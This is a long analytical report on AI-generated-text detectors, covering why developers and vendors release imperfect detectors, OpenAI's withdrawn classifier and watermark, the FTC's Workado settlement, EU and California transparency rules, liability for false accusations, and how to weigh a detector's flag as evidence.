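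Any such choice needs regular review. University of Kentucky's *AI Detectors* warns that a detector's performance changes as companies release and retire AI models, often within a semester. Portland Community College in Oregon is testing Pangram with a limited group and hasn't committed to it. Its *Pangram AI Detection* describes the tool as possible short-term support while departments change how they assess students. Washington State and Waterloo have told instructors to make the same changes without a detector.

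## What do developers gain from releasing an unreliable detector?

Universities pay for detectors and deal with the resulting disputes with students, while the companies that make them bear few of the consequences of a false accusation. Revenue is an obvious motive for companies that sell detectors, but AI developers have mostly given theirs away. OpenAI said it released its 2023 classifier to learn from the public, and its conduct is about equally consistent with that explanation and with a wish for good publicity. The best-documented commercial concern at an AI developer was about a detector that was too effective.

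### What each motive predicts

Releasing an unreliable detector can serve safety, reputation, revenue and legal protection at once. But a company would probably behave differently depending on which of these it cared about most.

| Main motive | Timing | Warnings | Access | Follow-up research | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Soon after the risk appears | Specific and prominent | People who can check the results | Published findings on errors in use | Prompt, if the tool does more harm than good |
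| Reputation | During public alarm | Brief and reassuring | Open and free | Little after the publicity fades | Quiet, once the tool is embarrassing |
| Revenue | As soon as customers will pay | Less prominent than the accuracy claims | Paying customers, with free trials | Steady, to keep up with rivals | Rare while sales hold up |
| Legal protection | Before a deadline or a lawsuit | Broad, often in the terms of service | As much as the law requires | Enough to show compliance | When the legal risk exceeds the benefit |

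Timing is the least useful of these clues for the detectors of early 2023, because a company would have acted soon after ChatGPT appeared whether it was worried about cheating or about press coverage.

### Learning from public use

OpenAI connected its classifier to safety when announcing it. The company expected the tool to matter to journalists and disinformation researchers as well as teachers, and described its mission as deploying language models "safely, in direct contact with affected communities".

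Even a weak classifier could help against disinformation. Suppose a researcher runs 100 long articles from a suspicious website through a detector with OpenAI's published error rates, and treats 17 or more flags as a sign of AI. If the errors are independent, this test would catch about 99% of sites written entirely by AI and wrongly accuse fewer than 1% of sites written entirely by people. The same tool is far less useful to a teacher checking one essay, but OpenAI released it as a web page for pasting in text, which suits the teacher better than the researcher.

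The warnings fit a safety motive well, since OpenAI published both error rates and a list of limitations with the tool. The four authors also included two researchers working on the watermark and Jan Leike, who led the company's research on making AI systems follow human intentions. Even if they were sincere, others at the company could have had different motives.

OpenAI's decision to release its detector to the public is harder to explain. If it had mainly wanted to measure errors, it could have limited access to selected testers, as it later did with its image classifier, and given them essays of known origin. When it withdrew the detector in July 2023, OpenAI wrote that it was "working to incorporate feedback" but didn't say what the feedback had shown.

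At least one vendor also began without an obvious commercial plan. Edward Tian built GPTZero over the winter break of his final year at Princeton and put it on a free hosting page, which crashed within a week as 30,000 people tried to use it. In *'We don't want to be a policeman of the Internet'*, Lichtenberg (2026) quotes Tian as saying "I never wanted to be a founder". Tian had accepted a journalism fellowship, and now describes detection as a sort of "band-aid" for larger questions about writing. His memory of his own motives may be unreliable, but he did release the tool for free before he had a company to profit from it.

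### Answering public alarm

Gizmodo inferred that OpenAI released its classifier "to quell fears about its products", but OpenAI gave a different reason. The timing fits Gizmodo's explanation, and the classifier let OpenAI offer schools some help while their students kept using ChatGPT. But a company trying to calm people would have little reason to announce that its tool missed about three quarters of AI-written text.

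The Decoder proposed almost the opposite motive, which it called "anti-marketing". It suggested that OpenAI may have wanted to show that AI detectors, including its own, don't work. It argued that detectors give schools a false sense of control and encourage them to "play detective" instead of finding good uses for AI. This theory would explain the frank warnings, and it fits OpenAI's later advice to teachers that detectors don't work. It fits less well with OpenAI's claim that the classifier was "significantly more reliable" than its predecessor, and with the company's hope of sharing better methods later.

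The same release can therefore look like an attempt to reassure schools about detection or to discourage them from using it. Internal documents would be better evidence of the motive than the announcement, but published accounts of the documents that reached the Wall Street Journal in 2024 concern the watermark.

Vendors also need publicity, and they gain more when people are alarmed. Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, calls himself a "slop janitor" and has posted his detector's results about named journalists. Requarth suggests that Spero may be on a sincere crusade but too confident in his product, or that the company may be running a campaign in which it co-writes research, gets press coverage, stirs up anger online and then sells subscriptions to worried publishers. Requarth couldn't say which was right. Requarth later accepted that Pangram is quite accurate on wholly AI-written text,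 but still objected to the public accusations.

The accusations are hard to reconcile with Pangram's own advice. A technical report that Spero co-wrote in 2024 discouraged using the classifier "as a sole arbiter of academic integrity". Two years later, he posted that Pangram had scanned 871 articles by one journalist and labeled nine from a single fortnight as fully AI-generated, and he called the results "receipts".

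Nine flags are much stronger evidence than one. At Pangram's advertised false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, 871 human-written articles would produce 0.09 false flags on average. That calculation assumes the journalist's style is no more likely than anyone else's to trigger the detector, which an outsider can't easily check. Pangram gets publicity from the accusation whether or not it is right.

### Selling detection

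Lichtenberg reports that GPTZero has more than 20 million registered users and $30 million in annual recurring revenue. Superhuman, formerly called Grammarly, agreed to buy it in June 2026. The companies didn't disclose the price, but a source told Lichtenberg that the deal returned at least ten times the $13.5 million GPTZero had raised.

Turnitin can sell AI detection to its existing customers. Sacra's investment research piece *Bundled Trust Threatens GPTZero* notes that teachers already open Turnitin's plagiarism report while they grade, and that AI detection appears in the same place under an existing license or as an add-on. A school that gets a detector this way may never compare its error rates with a competitor's.

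A profit motive can lead vendors to reduce errors if their customers can compare products, and the best commercial detectors have improved a great deal since 2023. OpenAI, which had no sales of its classifier to protect, withdrew the tool without replacing it. But customers notice some errors more easily than others. A teacher who recognizes a chatbot's essay will notice if the detector misses it, but may mistake a false flag on an honest student for a correct detection.

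False positives can bring in customers. Betts (2026), in *The AI Detection False Economy*, describes running an article written without AI through several detectors. They returned scores including 100%, 78% and 42%, and some asked for payment before giving any result. Requarth suggests authors may subscribe to Pangram to check their own writing for false positives before anyone else does.

Grammarly markets its detector partly as a way for writers to check their own work. It says the score helps users gauge "before submission" how likely their text is to be flagged, according to a passage GPTZero quotes in a review of Grammarly, its competitor. Honest writers can therefore become customers because they fear being wrongly flagged by another company's detector. This doesn't show that any vendor tolerates errors to attract them.

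### Companies that sell both detection and disguise

Grammarly's *Free AI Writing Assistance* lists an "AI Detector" and an "AI Humanizer" next to each other in its menu of tools. Carleton College's *Grammarly Revisited* explains that the humanizer works essentially like Grammarly's paraphraser, which rewrites text in a different tone, but is meant more specifically to make AI text sound natural. Users can pick a sample voice or create one from their own writing.

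Buying GPTZero gives Superhuman, the company behind Grammarly, a second detector alongside its tools for generating and rewriting text. The Next Web's *A Princeton grad’s $30M AI detector is selling to Superhuman* describes this as selling "the poison and the antidote in one suite". It also reports that education brings in about a third of Grammarly's annual revenue of more than $700 million. The company therefore has to please both students who write with AI and institutions that want to catch some of them.

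Someone may use Superhuman's humanizer to make an AI-drafted email sound less stiff, without meaning to deceive anyone, and a change of tone may not fool a detector anyway. Makers of other humanizers are more explicit about their purpose, and Karr and colleagues collected some of their guarantees of evading detection. Superhuman also offers tools that record how a document was written, which could help an honest student more than another detector score would.

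According to Tech Brew's *The AI writing loop is eating itself*, which summarizes a New York Times report, Grammarly's head of education described the contest as "ultimately, a dead end". The Times also found that Grammarly was telling students to use AI responsibly while running TikTok ads that urged them to "choose edits that feel true to you".

When it announced the deal, Superhuman called Grammarly's detector one of its fastest-growing products. It also acknowledged that "one tool might flag a sentence as AI-generated, while another does not", and presented this as a reason to use more than one. But when two detectors disagree about a sentence that a person wrote, one of them is wrong, and the customer can't tell which from their results alone.

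QuillBot, best known for its paraphrasing tool, also has a free detector. QuillBot's *Cultural Bias and AI Detection* retells the TOEFL experiment and then recommends the company's detector as a fairer alternative. It says the detector avoids bias by distinguishing AI-generated text from "AI-refined" text, but gives no error rates for non-native writers. The distinction is useful to teachers who allow help with grammar, and it also benefits QuillBot, whose main business is refining text.

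Both companies have a clear conflict of interest because they offer a detector and also sell rewriting, which a student who fears being flagged has a reason to pay for. It is speculation that either company would make its detector less accurate to sell more rewriting. Superhuman says Grammarly's detector ranks highly on RAID, the public benchmark.

### Disclaimers and who takes the blame

Makers of detectors commonly tell customers not to treat a score as proof, but some go much further. Grammarly says its percentage shouldn't serve as "an objective source of truth". Originality.ai's terms of service, which Requarth quotes, forbid customers to use a result in any way that could have "a legal or material impact" on the person it concerns, including in decisions about education and employment. Taken literally, this would rule out some of the main uses of a detector, such as lowering a student's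 grade or turning down a freelancer because of a result.

A disclaimer moves responsibility to the user. If a teacher punishes a student based on a score alone, the vendor can reply that the teacher ignored its instructions. A disclaimer can also be honest advice, and a vendor that hid its errors would be worse.

Universities can pass responsibility on to individual teachers. Requarth reports that the University of Texas at Austin banned outside detectors for evaluating student work and warned that faculty who bought one with their own credit card could be "personally liable for paying any damages or legal costs". A teacher there who ignored the ban could have no protection from either the vendor or the university.

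One way to judge whether a developer is trying to prevent harm or only to avoid blame is to see what it does besides warning people. When Turnitin stopped showing scores below 20%, teachers could no longer misuse those scores, whether or not they had read the instructions. After a warning against relying on the score alone, teachers can still do so. Accusers at Washington State often relied on a score alone even though the university's rules prohibited it. A developer that knows this can't reasonably expect a sentence in its terms of service to prevent misuse.

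So far, students who have sued after a detector flagged them have mostly sued the university that punished them rather than the detector's vendor. Newby sued Adelphi, and Rignol sued Yale. How far a disclaimer would protect a vendor in court is a separate question.

### An illustration of the incentive

A simple model shows why the maker's share of the harm matters. A release pays the maker if

B > s × n × f × H

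where B is the maker's benefit from sales, publicity or goodwill, n is the number of human-written texts that people check, and f is the false positive rate. H is the average harm per false flag, and s is the share of that harm that the maker bears through lost customers, legal claims or bad press. Economists call the rest of the harm an externality, a cost that falls on other people.

The figures in this example are invented, apart from the 9% false positive rate of OpenAI's classifier. If people check a million human-written texts, the classifier falsely flags 90,000 of them. Most false flags lead to nothing, but a few do serious harm. If we assume the average harm is $100, the total is $9 million. We also assume the release is worth $500,000 to the maker.

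| | Maker bears 0.1% of the harm (s = 0.001) | Maker bears all of it (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the maker | $9,000 | $9 million |
| Result of releasing | Gain of $491,000 | Loss of $8.5 million |
| False positive rate at which release stops paying | None | 0.5% |
| Saving from cutting the rate from 9% to 1% | $8,000 | $8 million |

With s at 0.001, releasing the detector would be profitable even if it flagged every human-written text, because the maker's cost would be only $100,000. The maker also has little reason to improve the detector, since cutting the false positive rate to 1% would save it less than a month of an engineer's pay. If the maker bore all the harm, it could spend millions on the same improvement and still save money overall.

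B is fixed in the model, which is unrealistic. A detector that flagged everyone would lose its customers, so a vendor has some reason to avoid false flags even if it never faces a lawsuit. The model also leaves out how catching AI text benefits other people. If honest students and readers gained $10 million from this detector, releasing it would do more good than harm, but a maker that had to pay for all the harm would still lose money.

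OpenAI probably bore very little of the harm caused by its 2023 classifier, because the tool was free, it came with warnings, and no school had a contract to cancel. Turnitin bears more, because universities can switch its detector off, as Vanderbilt and Waterloo have done. But Turnitin's customers are universities, so it bears only the harm that they notice and care about.

This difference may also explain why OpenAI withdrew its detector while vendors usually adjust theirs. OpenAI gave up very little by taking down a free web page, but a vendor would lose a product it depends on, so it has a strong reason to change a threshold or a minimum length and keep selling. That dependence also gives vendors a steadier reason than OpenAI had to fund further research.

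### When a good detector costs the company users

An AI developer can lose business by releasing a reliable detector. OpenAI's classifier caught so little AI text that it posed little risk to ChatGPT's users. A reliable watermark would expose far more of them, including people who are allowed to use AI but would rather not advertise it. OpenAI's 2023 survey of its users suggested that a watermark could drive some of them to rivals.

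Willison argues that a watermark might make sense if ChatGPT were the only chatbot. But there are several good ones, so a determined cheat can switch, which makes watermarking "both ineffective and a competitive disadvantage" for the company that does it. If a company loses more from departing customers than it gains in goodwill, releasing a detector leaves it worse off even if the detector has no false positives, and better detection makes the loss larger. Such a company can do better by releasing a weak detector and withholding a strong one.

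OpenAI's record resembles this pattern. The Decoder (2024), summarizing the Wall Street Journal's report, wrote that releasing the watermark was "just a matter of pressing a button". The survey shows that OpenAI had measured the commercial risk, but not that OpenAI based its decision on that risk.

OpenAI released the classifier in January 2023, before the survey and several months before the watermark was ready, so it didn't choose a weak detector over a finished strong one. This counts against the simplest version of the theory. The theory is a more plausible explanation of what came later, when OpenAI had a working watermark and offered the public no way to identify ChatGPT's text.

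OpenAI's stated concerns about evasion and non-native speakers are also plausible reasons for the delay, and its later tests on edited text support the concern about evasion. OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) adds that its teams had prioritized audio and images over text because people widely considered them riskier. A company could hold all these views sincerely and still be relieved that they suited its commercial interest.

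EU law weakened the competitive argument in 2026 by requiring rivals to mark their text too. OpenAI and Anthropic both give compliance as the reason for their text watermarks. Barnes & Thornburg, a law firm, drew the same conclusion about Anthropic because it disclosed its watermark in a help-center update, without a product launch.

The companies' choices outside Europe are more informative, since EU law doesn't directly explain them. OpenAI left its watermark off by default there. Anthropic applies its watermark worldwide, but says this is because "we don't yet have a durable way to scope it by region" and that it will keep evaluating other approaches.

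## What does the law require of companies that release detectors?

The EU law that led OpenAI and Anthropic to watermark their text applies to companies whose AI systems generate content. A vendor that only sells a detector mainly has to follow an older rule against making advertising claims it can't support. Neither rule sets a maximum error rate.

### Workado's 98% claim

In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, accused the detection vendor Workado of misleading its customers. Workado had advertised that its detector was more than 98% accurate on all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. It had told customers that it developed the detector with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. But according to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the company had trained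 or tuned the model to classify only academic writing, while its users submitted marketing content.

In tests, the detector was about 53% accurate on non-academic writing. Chris Mufarrige, director of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said in the agency's announcement that the product "did no better than a coin toss".

The comparison depends on what the 53% measures. The announcement describes it as accuracy on "general-purpose content", which suggests a mixture of human and AI text. But the FTC's legal analysis refers to "non-academic AI-generated text", which would make it a true positive rate. Workado's claim was far off on either reading. But a detector that flagged 53% of AI text and 1% of human text would still provide strong evidence with each flag, with a likelihood ratio of 53, even though it would miss 47% of AI text.

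The case ended in a settlement, and the FTC approved the final order 3–0 in August 2025. Workado may make a claim about how well its detectors work only if the claim isn't misleading and the company already has competent and reliable evidence for it. The terms that the FTC published for comment require this evidence to be sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness". Timeliness matters for detectors because a new AI model can make last year's test results irrelevant.

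Under the same terms, Workado has to keep its evidence and describe it on the product's web page within a day of making a claim. It also has to email eligible customers about the settlement and send the FTC a compliance report after one year and then annually for three more. The restrictions cover tools for detecting AI images and video as well as text, and generally last 20 years. The terms don't require Workado to pay a fine or refund anyone, but each future violation could cost it up to $53,088.

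The FTC had taken a similar approach in November 2024 to Evolv Technologies, which sells AI-based weapon scanners to schools and stadiums. It alleged that Evolv had made false claims about how well the scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless items. Like the Workado order, the settlement barred unsupported claims, but it also let some schools cancel their contracts. Neither settlement compensated people the products had wrongly flagged.

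### Is an admitted error rate lawful?

The Workado order restricts what the company says about its detector but does not limit how often the detector can be wrong. If OpenAI had test results to support the error rates it published in 2023, it made no false claim, however many honest students its classifier flagged. Releasing a detector with a high error rate may therefore be lawful if the company openly discloses that rate.

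The Workado case concerned errors that contradicted the company's claims. The law is less clear about errors that are rare on average but common for some writers. Suppose a vendor truthfully advertises a 1% false positive rate but knows that the rate for English learners is 10%. The FTC could argue that the average misleads a language school. It made a similar argument about Workado, which had advertised its model for every kind of text when it was suited to only one.

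The order binds only Workado, but the law behind it applies to other vendors too. The law doesn't necessarily require independent testing, so a company may be able to rely on its own results. Pangram could itself have run the very large test needed to confirm its advertised false positive rate, although its customers would have trouble checking it.

This kind of enforcement can also give companies a reason not to publish error rates. If a company never publishes a false positive rate, the FTC has no number to challenge, though the company would still need evidence to call its detector "reliable".

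The FTC can also act against "unfair" practices, and this power fits false accusations better. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. A student whose university scans every essay can't avoid the detector, even if the company states its error rate truthfully. The FTC would still have to show that the harm outweighed the value of catching AI text. It didn't argue unfairness against Workado.

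### The EU's duty to make AI output detectable

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems for generating text, images, audio or video to ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, taking account of cost and the state of the art. A company that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

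Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act doesn't cover a detector that only judges other people's text. The Act has stricter rules for high-risk systems, including AI meant to detect prohibited behavior by students during tests. Those rules apply more clearly to exam-monitoring software than to a detector for take-home essays, and the EU has postponed them.

The Act leaves most of the practical detail to Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026. Signing is voluntary, as the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page explains, but regulators will focus on whether signatories keep to the Code, which makes enforcement more predictable for signatories. Signing isn't conclusive proof that a company complies with the Act. On 18 November, the European Commission (2026) listed 103 signatories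 to the section for AI providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The obligations take effect in three stages. They have applied from launch to AI systems released in the EU since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) attributes this extension to a later law that amended the Act's timetable. By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detectors interoperable, so that people don't have to try each company's tool. Paul, Weiss, another law firm, gives the same dates.

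For images, audio, video and files such as PDFs, the Code generally requires both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough. Text shorter than 200 tokens (about 150 English words) needs no mark, because the drafters found that watermarks often don't work on such short passages.

Watermarks are still fairly weak just above that threshold, as OpenAI's results for 200-token passages showed. Bontcheva and colleagues acknowledge that shorter texts may give less reliable results and expect the threshold to fall as methods improve.

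The Code also covers style-based detection, which it calls "forensic detection". Its drafters judged that these methods weren't mature enough to meet the Act's requirements, so a company can add one to a mark but can't use it as a replacement. The Code calls for recognizing the output of the company's own system, which is harder than telling AI writing from human writing in general. The good test results for Pangram and GPTZero therefore don't show that the drafters were too strict.

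### Who can test a text?

Signatories must provide a detector for their marks, in principle for free. A company with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for unusually heavy use if the detector is expensive to run. Even then, it can't charge regulators, journalists, researchers, civil society groups or educational institutions.

The public should have access to the detector wherever they may encounter the content. As an exception, a company may withhold a detector for text watermarks from the public to the extent that it is less reliable and could give "misleading or low-confidence results". The company must still give access to "verified expert end-users with a legitimate need", with suitable safeguards, and must end the restriction once the industry has adopted more reliable methods.

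The Code's list of expert users includes "educational and research organisations". A university could therefore get access to a detector that its developer considers too unreliable for the public, and use it in misconduct cases. The Code requires companies to verify these users, but it identifies them mainly by type of organization. Universities have already misused detectors that came with clear warnings.

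Accused students aren't on the list, so a restricted watermark detector could create the same imbalance as Turnitin's detector at Washington State University, where one objection was that only instructors could see the score. The Code offers some protection. A detector's results must be easy to understand and, where feasible, show which kind of mark they are based on. Whoever runs the test must be able to download a signed record with the time and a digital fingerprint of the text. If the university shared that record, the student could at least check that the university had tested the right version of the essay.

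Signatories also can't simply withdraw a detector, as OpenAI did with its classifier in 2023. A replacement must work at least as well and recognize content the company has already marked. A company that withdraws a detector without replacing it must give it to the authorities. These rules make sense for a watermark, because marked texts will circulate for years after the company changes its method. They would be harmful for a style-based detector that turned out to be unreliable, which is another reason to treat the two differently.

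Signatories promise not to sell or promote tools made to circumvent the marks. That could rule out some "humanizers", although a tool that changes a text's tone may remove a watermark without being made for that purpose. Superhuman and QuillBot, which sell both rewriting and detection, weren't on the Commission's November list of signatories.

### How low is a low error rate?

The Code says companies will demonstrate "low error rates" but doesn't say how low. It defines an error rate as the probability that a detector misclassifies content as AI-generated, and notes that false positives can damage trust. A company could presumably call either 1% or 0.01% low. If universities tested 100,000 human-written essays, a 1% rate would produce about 1,000 false positives, and a 0.01% rate about 10.

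Companies must test with both content that carries their mark and content that doesn't, and vary its length, subject and type. As far as possible, they must avoid material they used to build the system. They must check how well the mark survives ordinary changes, such as replacing words, paraphrasing, or translating a text into another language and back. They must also test whether someone can copy or alter a mark to misrepresent where a text came from.

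These tests would have revealed Workado's problem, since a detector that worked only on academic prose would fail on marketing copy. But until regulators endorse common benchmarks, companies may use their own. They have to show their documentation to the authorities on request, but the Code doesn't clearly require them to publish the results, so a university deciding whether to trust a match may know less about the error rate than the regulator.

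It was reasonable to leave a numerical limit on error rates out of the Code. Acceptable error rates differ between a single paragraph and a whole book, and a limit written in 2026 could soon be too lenient. A detector that flags almost nothing would also easily meet a limit on false positives alone. Requiring companies to publish false positive and false negative rates for texts of several lengths, as OpenAI has partly done, could have avoided these problems.

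The phrase "technically feasible" is also open to interpretation. Whether OpenAI's 17% detection rate on edited text is robust enough depends on what other companies can achieve. If every text watermark is about as fragile, a detector that misses most edited text may still comply with the law.

Interoperability could increase false positives, because checking an essay for more companies' watermarks produces more chance matches. To keep the combined false positive rate at 1% across ten companies, each detector would need a rate of about 0.1%. The Code lets companies meet the February deadline by sending queries to one another's detectors, building a shared detector, or labeling content with a "signpost" that shows which detector to use. A signpost could avoid much of the extra testing if it rarely appears by chance.

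### What Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have done

Anthropic's rollout shows how a company can follow the Code. Anthropic signed it as a provider of both AI models and the products built on them. Its list of models that watermark text has 19 entries, including several released before August 2026. The list covers the use of Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft as well as through Anthropic's own products.

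The watermark may be unreliable in six of the older models if a developer changes certain settings, such as "temperature", which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Short or heavily rewritten passages may also go undetected, as with any text watermark.

The text detector is in private preview. Regulators and law enforcement agencies can apply for access, as can journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers, schools and universities, and civil society groups in the EU. So can selected businesses that need to verify the marks on their own Claude output to comply with the Act. Anthropic says it plans to expand access over time.

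Anyone can use a separate tool, Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude*. It reads the signed metadata in image files and other supported formats, and the file never leaves the user's device. It doesn't check text, so a student can't use it on an essay.

Anthropic may also be marking more than the law requires. The AI Act exempts AI to the extent that it only helps with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter what the user supplied. Anthropic says its watermark applies to all text from supported models. A student who asks Claude to correct a long essay might therefore submit text with a faint watermark that the Act doesn't require, though light corrections may leave too little of it to detect.

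Google opened its SynthID detection website to everyone on 7 October 2026, after limiting it to selected testers for more than a year (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). The site checks pictures, video and audio for watermarks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the South Korean company Kakao (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). One website that detects several companies' watermarks is close to what the EU wants by February. SynthID can also mark text (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining SynthID*), but Simons doesn't list text among the formats the site checks. Google signed the same section of the Code as Anthropic, so it has promised expert users a way to test text too.

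The table compares these tools with OpenAI's as of early December 2026.

| Developer | Text watermark | Who can test text | Public checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Worldwide, on supported models | Eligible organizations, in a private preview | Files with Claude's signed metadata |
| Google | SynthID, used in Gemini | No text check listed for the public site | Images, video and audio |
| OpenAI | EU users of ChatGPT and Codex; optional for business customers | Approved researchers and expert organizations | Images, audio and PDFs |

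Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access to their text detectors, but the Code allows this, so the restrictions are weak evidence about their motives. A company worried about false accusations would restrict access, and so would one that didn't want to expose its users. OpenAI says in *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) that it contributed to the Code, along with hundreds of others, but that doesn't show that it asked for the exception for text.

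### California's law leaves out text

California's AI Transparency Act requires AI developers to provide a detection tool. Lawmakers passed it in 2024 and later delayed its start from 1 January to 2 August 2026 (Orrick, *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws*, 2025). The first requirements took effect on 2 August (Morgan Lewis, 2026).

Less than two months later, on 30 September, California changed the law again by enacting SB 1000, which took effect immediately. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that the bill removed an exemption for AI systems with a million or fewer monthly users. The bill also renamed the "AI detection tool" a "disclosure verification tool". The new name is more accurate, because the tool only has to show whether the company's own system made or altered a file. TechInformed had described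 even the original version as narrower than a general detector.

The tool must be free and open to the public, and must accept an uploaded file or a link. A company can direct people to another company's tool if that tool meets the requirements and can read the first company's marks. According to the text of SB 1000 published by CalMatters (2026), companies must also collect feedback on how well the tool works and use it when they try to improve the tool. The law doesn't set a maximum error rate. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so one that lasted a year would cost about $1.8 million.

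These duties cover images, video and audio, but not text. The law's definition of generative AI includes systems that write text, so a chatbot company can be subject to the law without having to make the essays its chatbot writes detectable.

A student falsely accused of using AI may have no way to run the test under either California or EU law. The tool that California requires companies to offer the public can't check essays. The EU requires a tool for essays but lets companies keep it from the public.

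### Who is liable when someone misuses a detector?

Suppose a vendor states its false positive rate accurately and warns customers never to rely on a score alone. A teacher ignores the warning and fails an honest student. False advertising law gives the FTC little reason to act, because the vendor told its customers the truth.

A new California employment law, SB 947, makes the user responsible in a similar situation. It bars employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or fire someone. If they rely primarily on one, a person has to corroborate the result, and the employer has to notify the worker and, if asked, describe the worker's data it used. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, wrote that no other US state had such a ban. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in September (*Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation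 AI Worker and Consumer Protections*, 2026).

If an AI-text detector counts as an automated decision system, a California employer couldn't fire a copywriter based on a score alone. Turnitin and other vendors already advise against relying only on a score in their instructions, and the law would make that advice binding on employers. But its ban covers only discipline and dismissal at work, so it wouldn't help a student, or a freelancer like Sally McGraw, whose prospective client chose someone else. Requiring corroboration may not protect employees much, because a manager who rereads the text after seeing a score of 98% may be influenced by the score.

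Students in the United States can challenge a university that broke its own rules, as Newby did. Suing the detector's vendor looks harder, because only the FTC can enforce the FTC Act and a student usually has no contract with the vendor. The student would probably have to argue negligence, meaning that the vendor failed to take reasonable care and this failure caused the harm. The vendor would reply that it had disclosed its error rate and that the university had ignored its instructions.

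The student's best answer is that the vendor could foresee the misuse. At Washington State, a third of the AI cases that reached hearing boards failed because the accuser had only a detector's result. A vendor that knows this could change the product, as Turnitin did when it hid scores below 20%. It is uncertain whether a court would require such a change, since students who have sued over detectors have mostly sued their universities.

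European data protection law may also apply to companies that release detectors. It generally forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. A student could argue that a detection vendor likewise makes the decision when a university treats the vendor's score as proof. The vendor could reply that its product scores only texts, while SCHUFA scored people.

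## Can an imperfect detector be released without these harms?

The law mostly lets developers decide what to publish about their detectors' errors, and lets schools decide what to do when a detector flags a student's work. Researchers and universities have proposed safer ways to do both. Most of these proposals would prevent some false accusations, but they rely on teachers and editors to handle flags more carefully than many have so far.

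### Publishing and testing error rates

*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) proposes that companies report watermark detectors' error rates separately for each language and type of content. Makers of style-based detectors could report theirs by text length and group of writers. They would also have to state the threshold for flagging text, because a false positive rate means little without it.

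Even detailed error rates may not apply to the texts a user wants to check. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, set a free version of Pangram's detector to flag 1% of the human writing in a test collection. Among web pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of the English-only ones and 28.5% of the bilingual ones. Error rates for groups of writers can also be hard to apply, since a teacher would have to know which students are autistic to use a rate for autistic students.

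*Heads we win, tails you lose* (Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2026) argues that schools shouldn't use detectors at all. One of its objections is that vendors measure false positives on writing from before ChatGPT, while today's students may have absorbed the style of the AI text they read. That is plausible, but a tester can collect new writing under supervision. One collection that Visokay and colleagues used includes 95 texts that recruited authors had recently written without AI.

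Independent testing before sale would make the published error rates more credible. Outsiders can already test commercial style-based detectors. Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from before 2022, and it flagged two, even with "mixed" results counted as flags. But a vendor can change its model or threshold after passing a test, so a certificate would have to lapse with each update. Nemecek and colleagues add that no body yet accredits auditors of watermark detectors, and that existing benchmarks measure different things.

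A detector could also return "uncertain" instead of always choosing between human and AI. GPTZero already labels its confidence in each document low, medium or high. But people may read "uncertain" as a mild accusation, which would bring back false flags like those from the "mixed" labels that Isley and colleagues counted. A vendor could avoid this by showing teachers the same blank result for uncertain essays and essays that look human, but the detector would then miss more AI text.

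### Banning punishment on a flag alone

For *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools* (Mashabane, 2026), nine South African universities described their policies. Some had dropped detectors, and many said a detector's result can't be conclusive evidence of misconduct. A similar rule at Washington State University didn't stop accusers from relying on a score alone.

A teacher who is told not to rely on the flag alone may look for other evidence to support it. Bassett and colleagues describe staff who see a high score and then search the essay for em dashes, tidy grammar or phrases such as "in conclusion". Those features may have raised the score, in which case the teacher is counting the same evidence twice. Whoever writes the rule therefore needs to specify what other evidence counts.

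### A flag as partial evidence

Suppose students submit 2,000 essays and AI wrote 100 of them, or 5%. A detector that flags 85% of AI essays and 1% of human ones will flag 85 AI essays and 19 human ones, so a flagged essay has about an 82% chance of being AI-written.

Now suppose that all 2,000 essays come from a group whose human writing the detector flags 10% of the time. If AI use is equally common in this group, the detector will produce 190 false flags alongside the 85 correct ones. The chance that a flag is correct then falls to about 31%, though the teacher may see the same score in both cases.

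A score can sometimes show that AI use is more likely than not even though nobody knows how common AI use is, although Bassett and colleagues argue that it never can. With the 1% false positive rate, a flagged essay is more likely AI-written than not if AI wrote more than about 1.2% of all the essays, which is probably true of many classes. With the 10% rate, that share would have to exceed 10.5%. The bigger obstacle is that the teacher doesn't know which false positive rate applies to this student.

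Other evidence can change the probability a lot. Suppose the teacher asks each flagged student to explain the essay, and 90% of students who wrote their own essay explain it well, compared with 30% of those who had AI write it.

| Chance that AI wrote the essay | 1% false positive rate | 10% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| After the flag | 82% | 31% |
| After the flag and a good explanation | 60% | 13% |
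| After the flag and a poor explanation | 97% | 76% |

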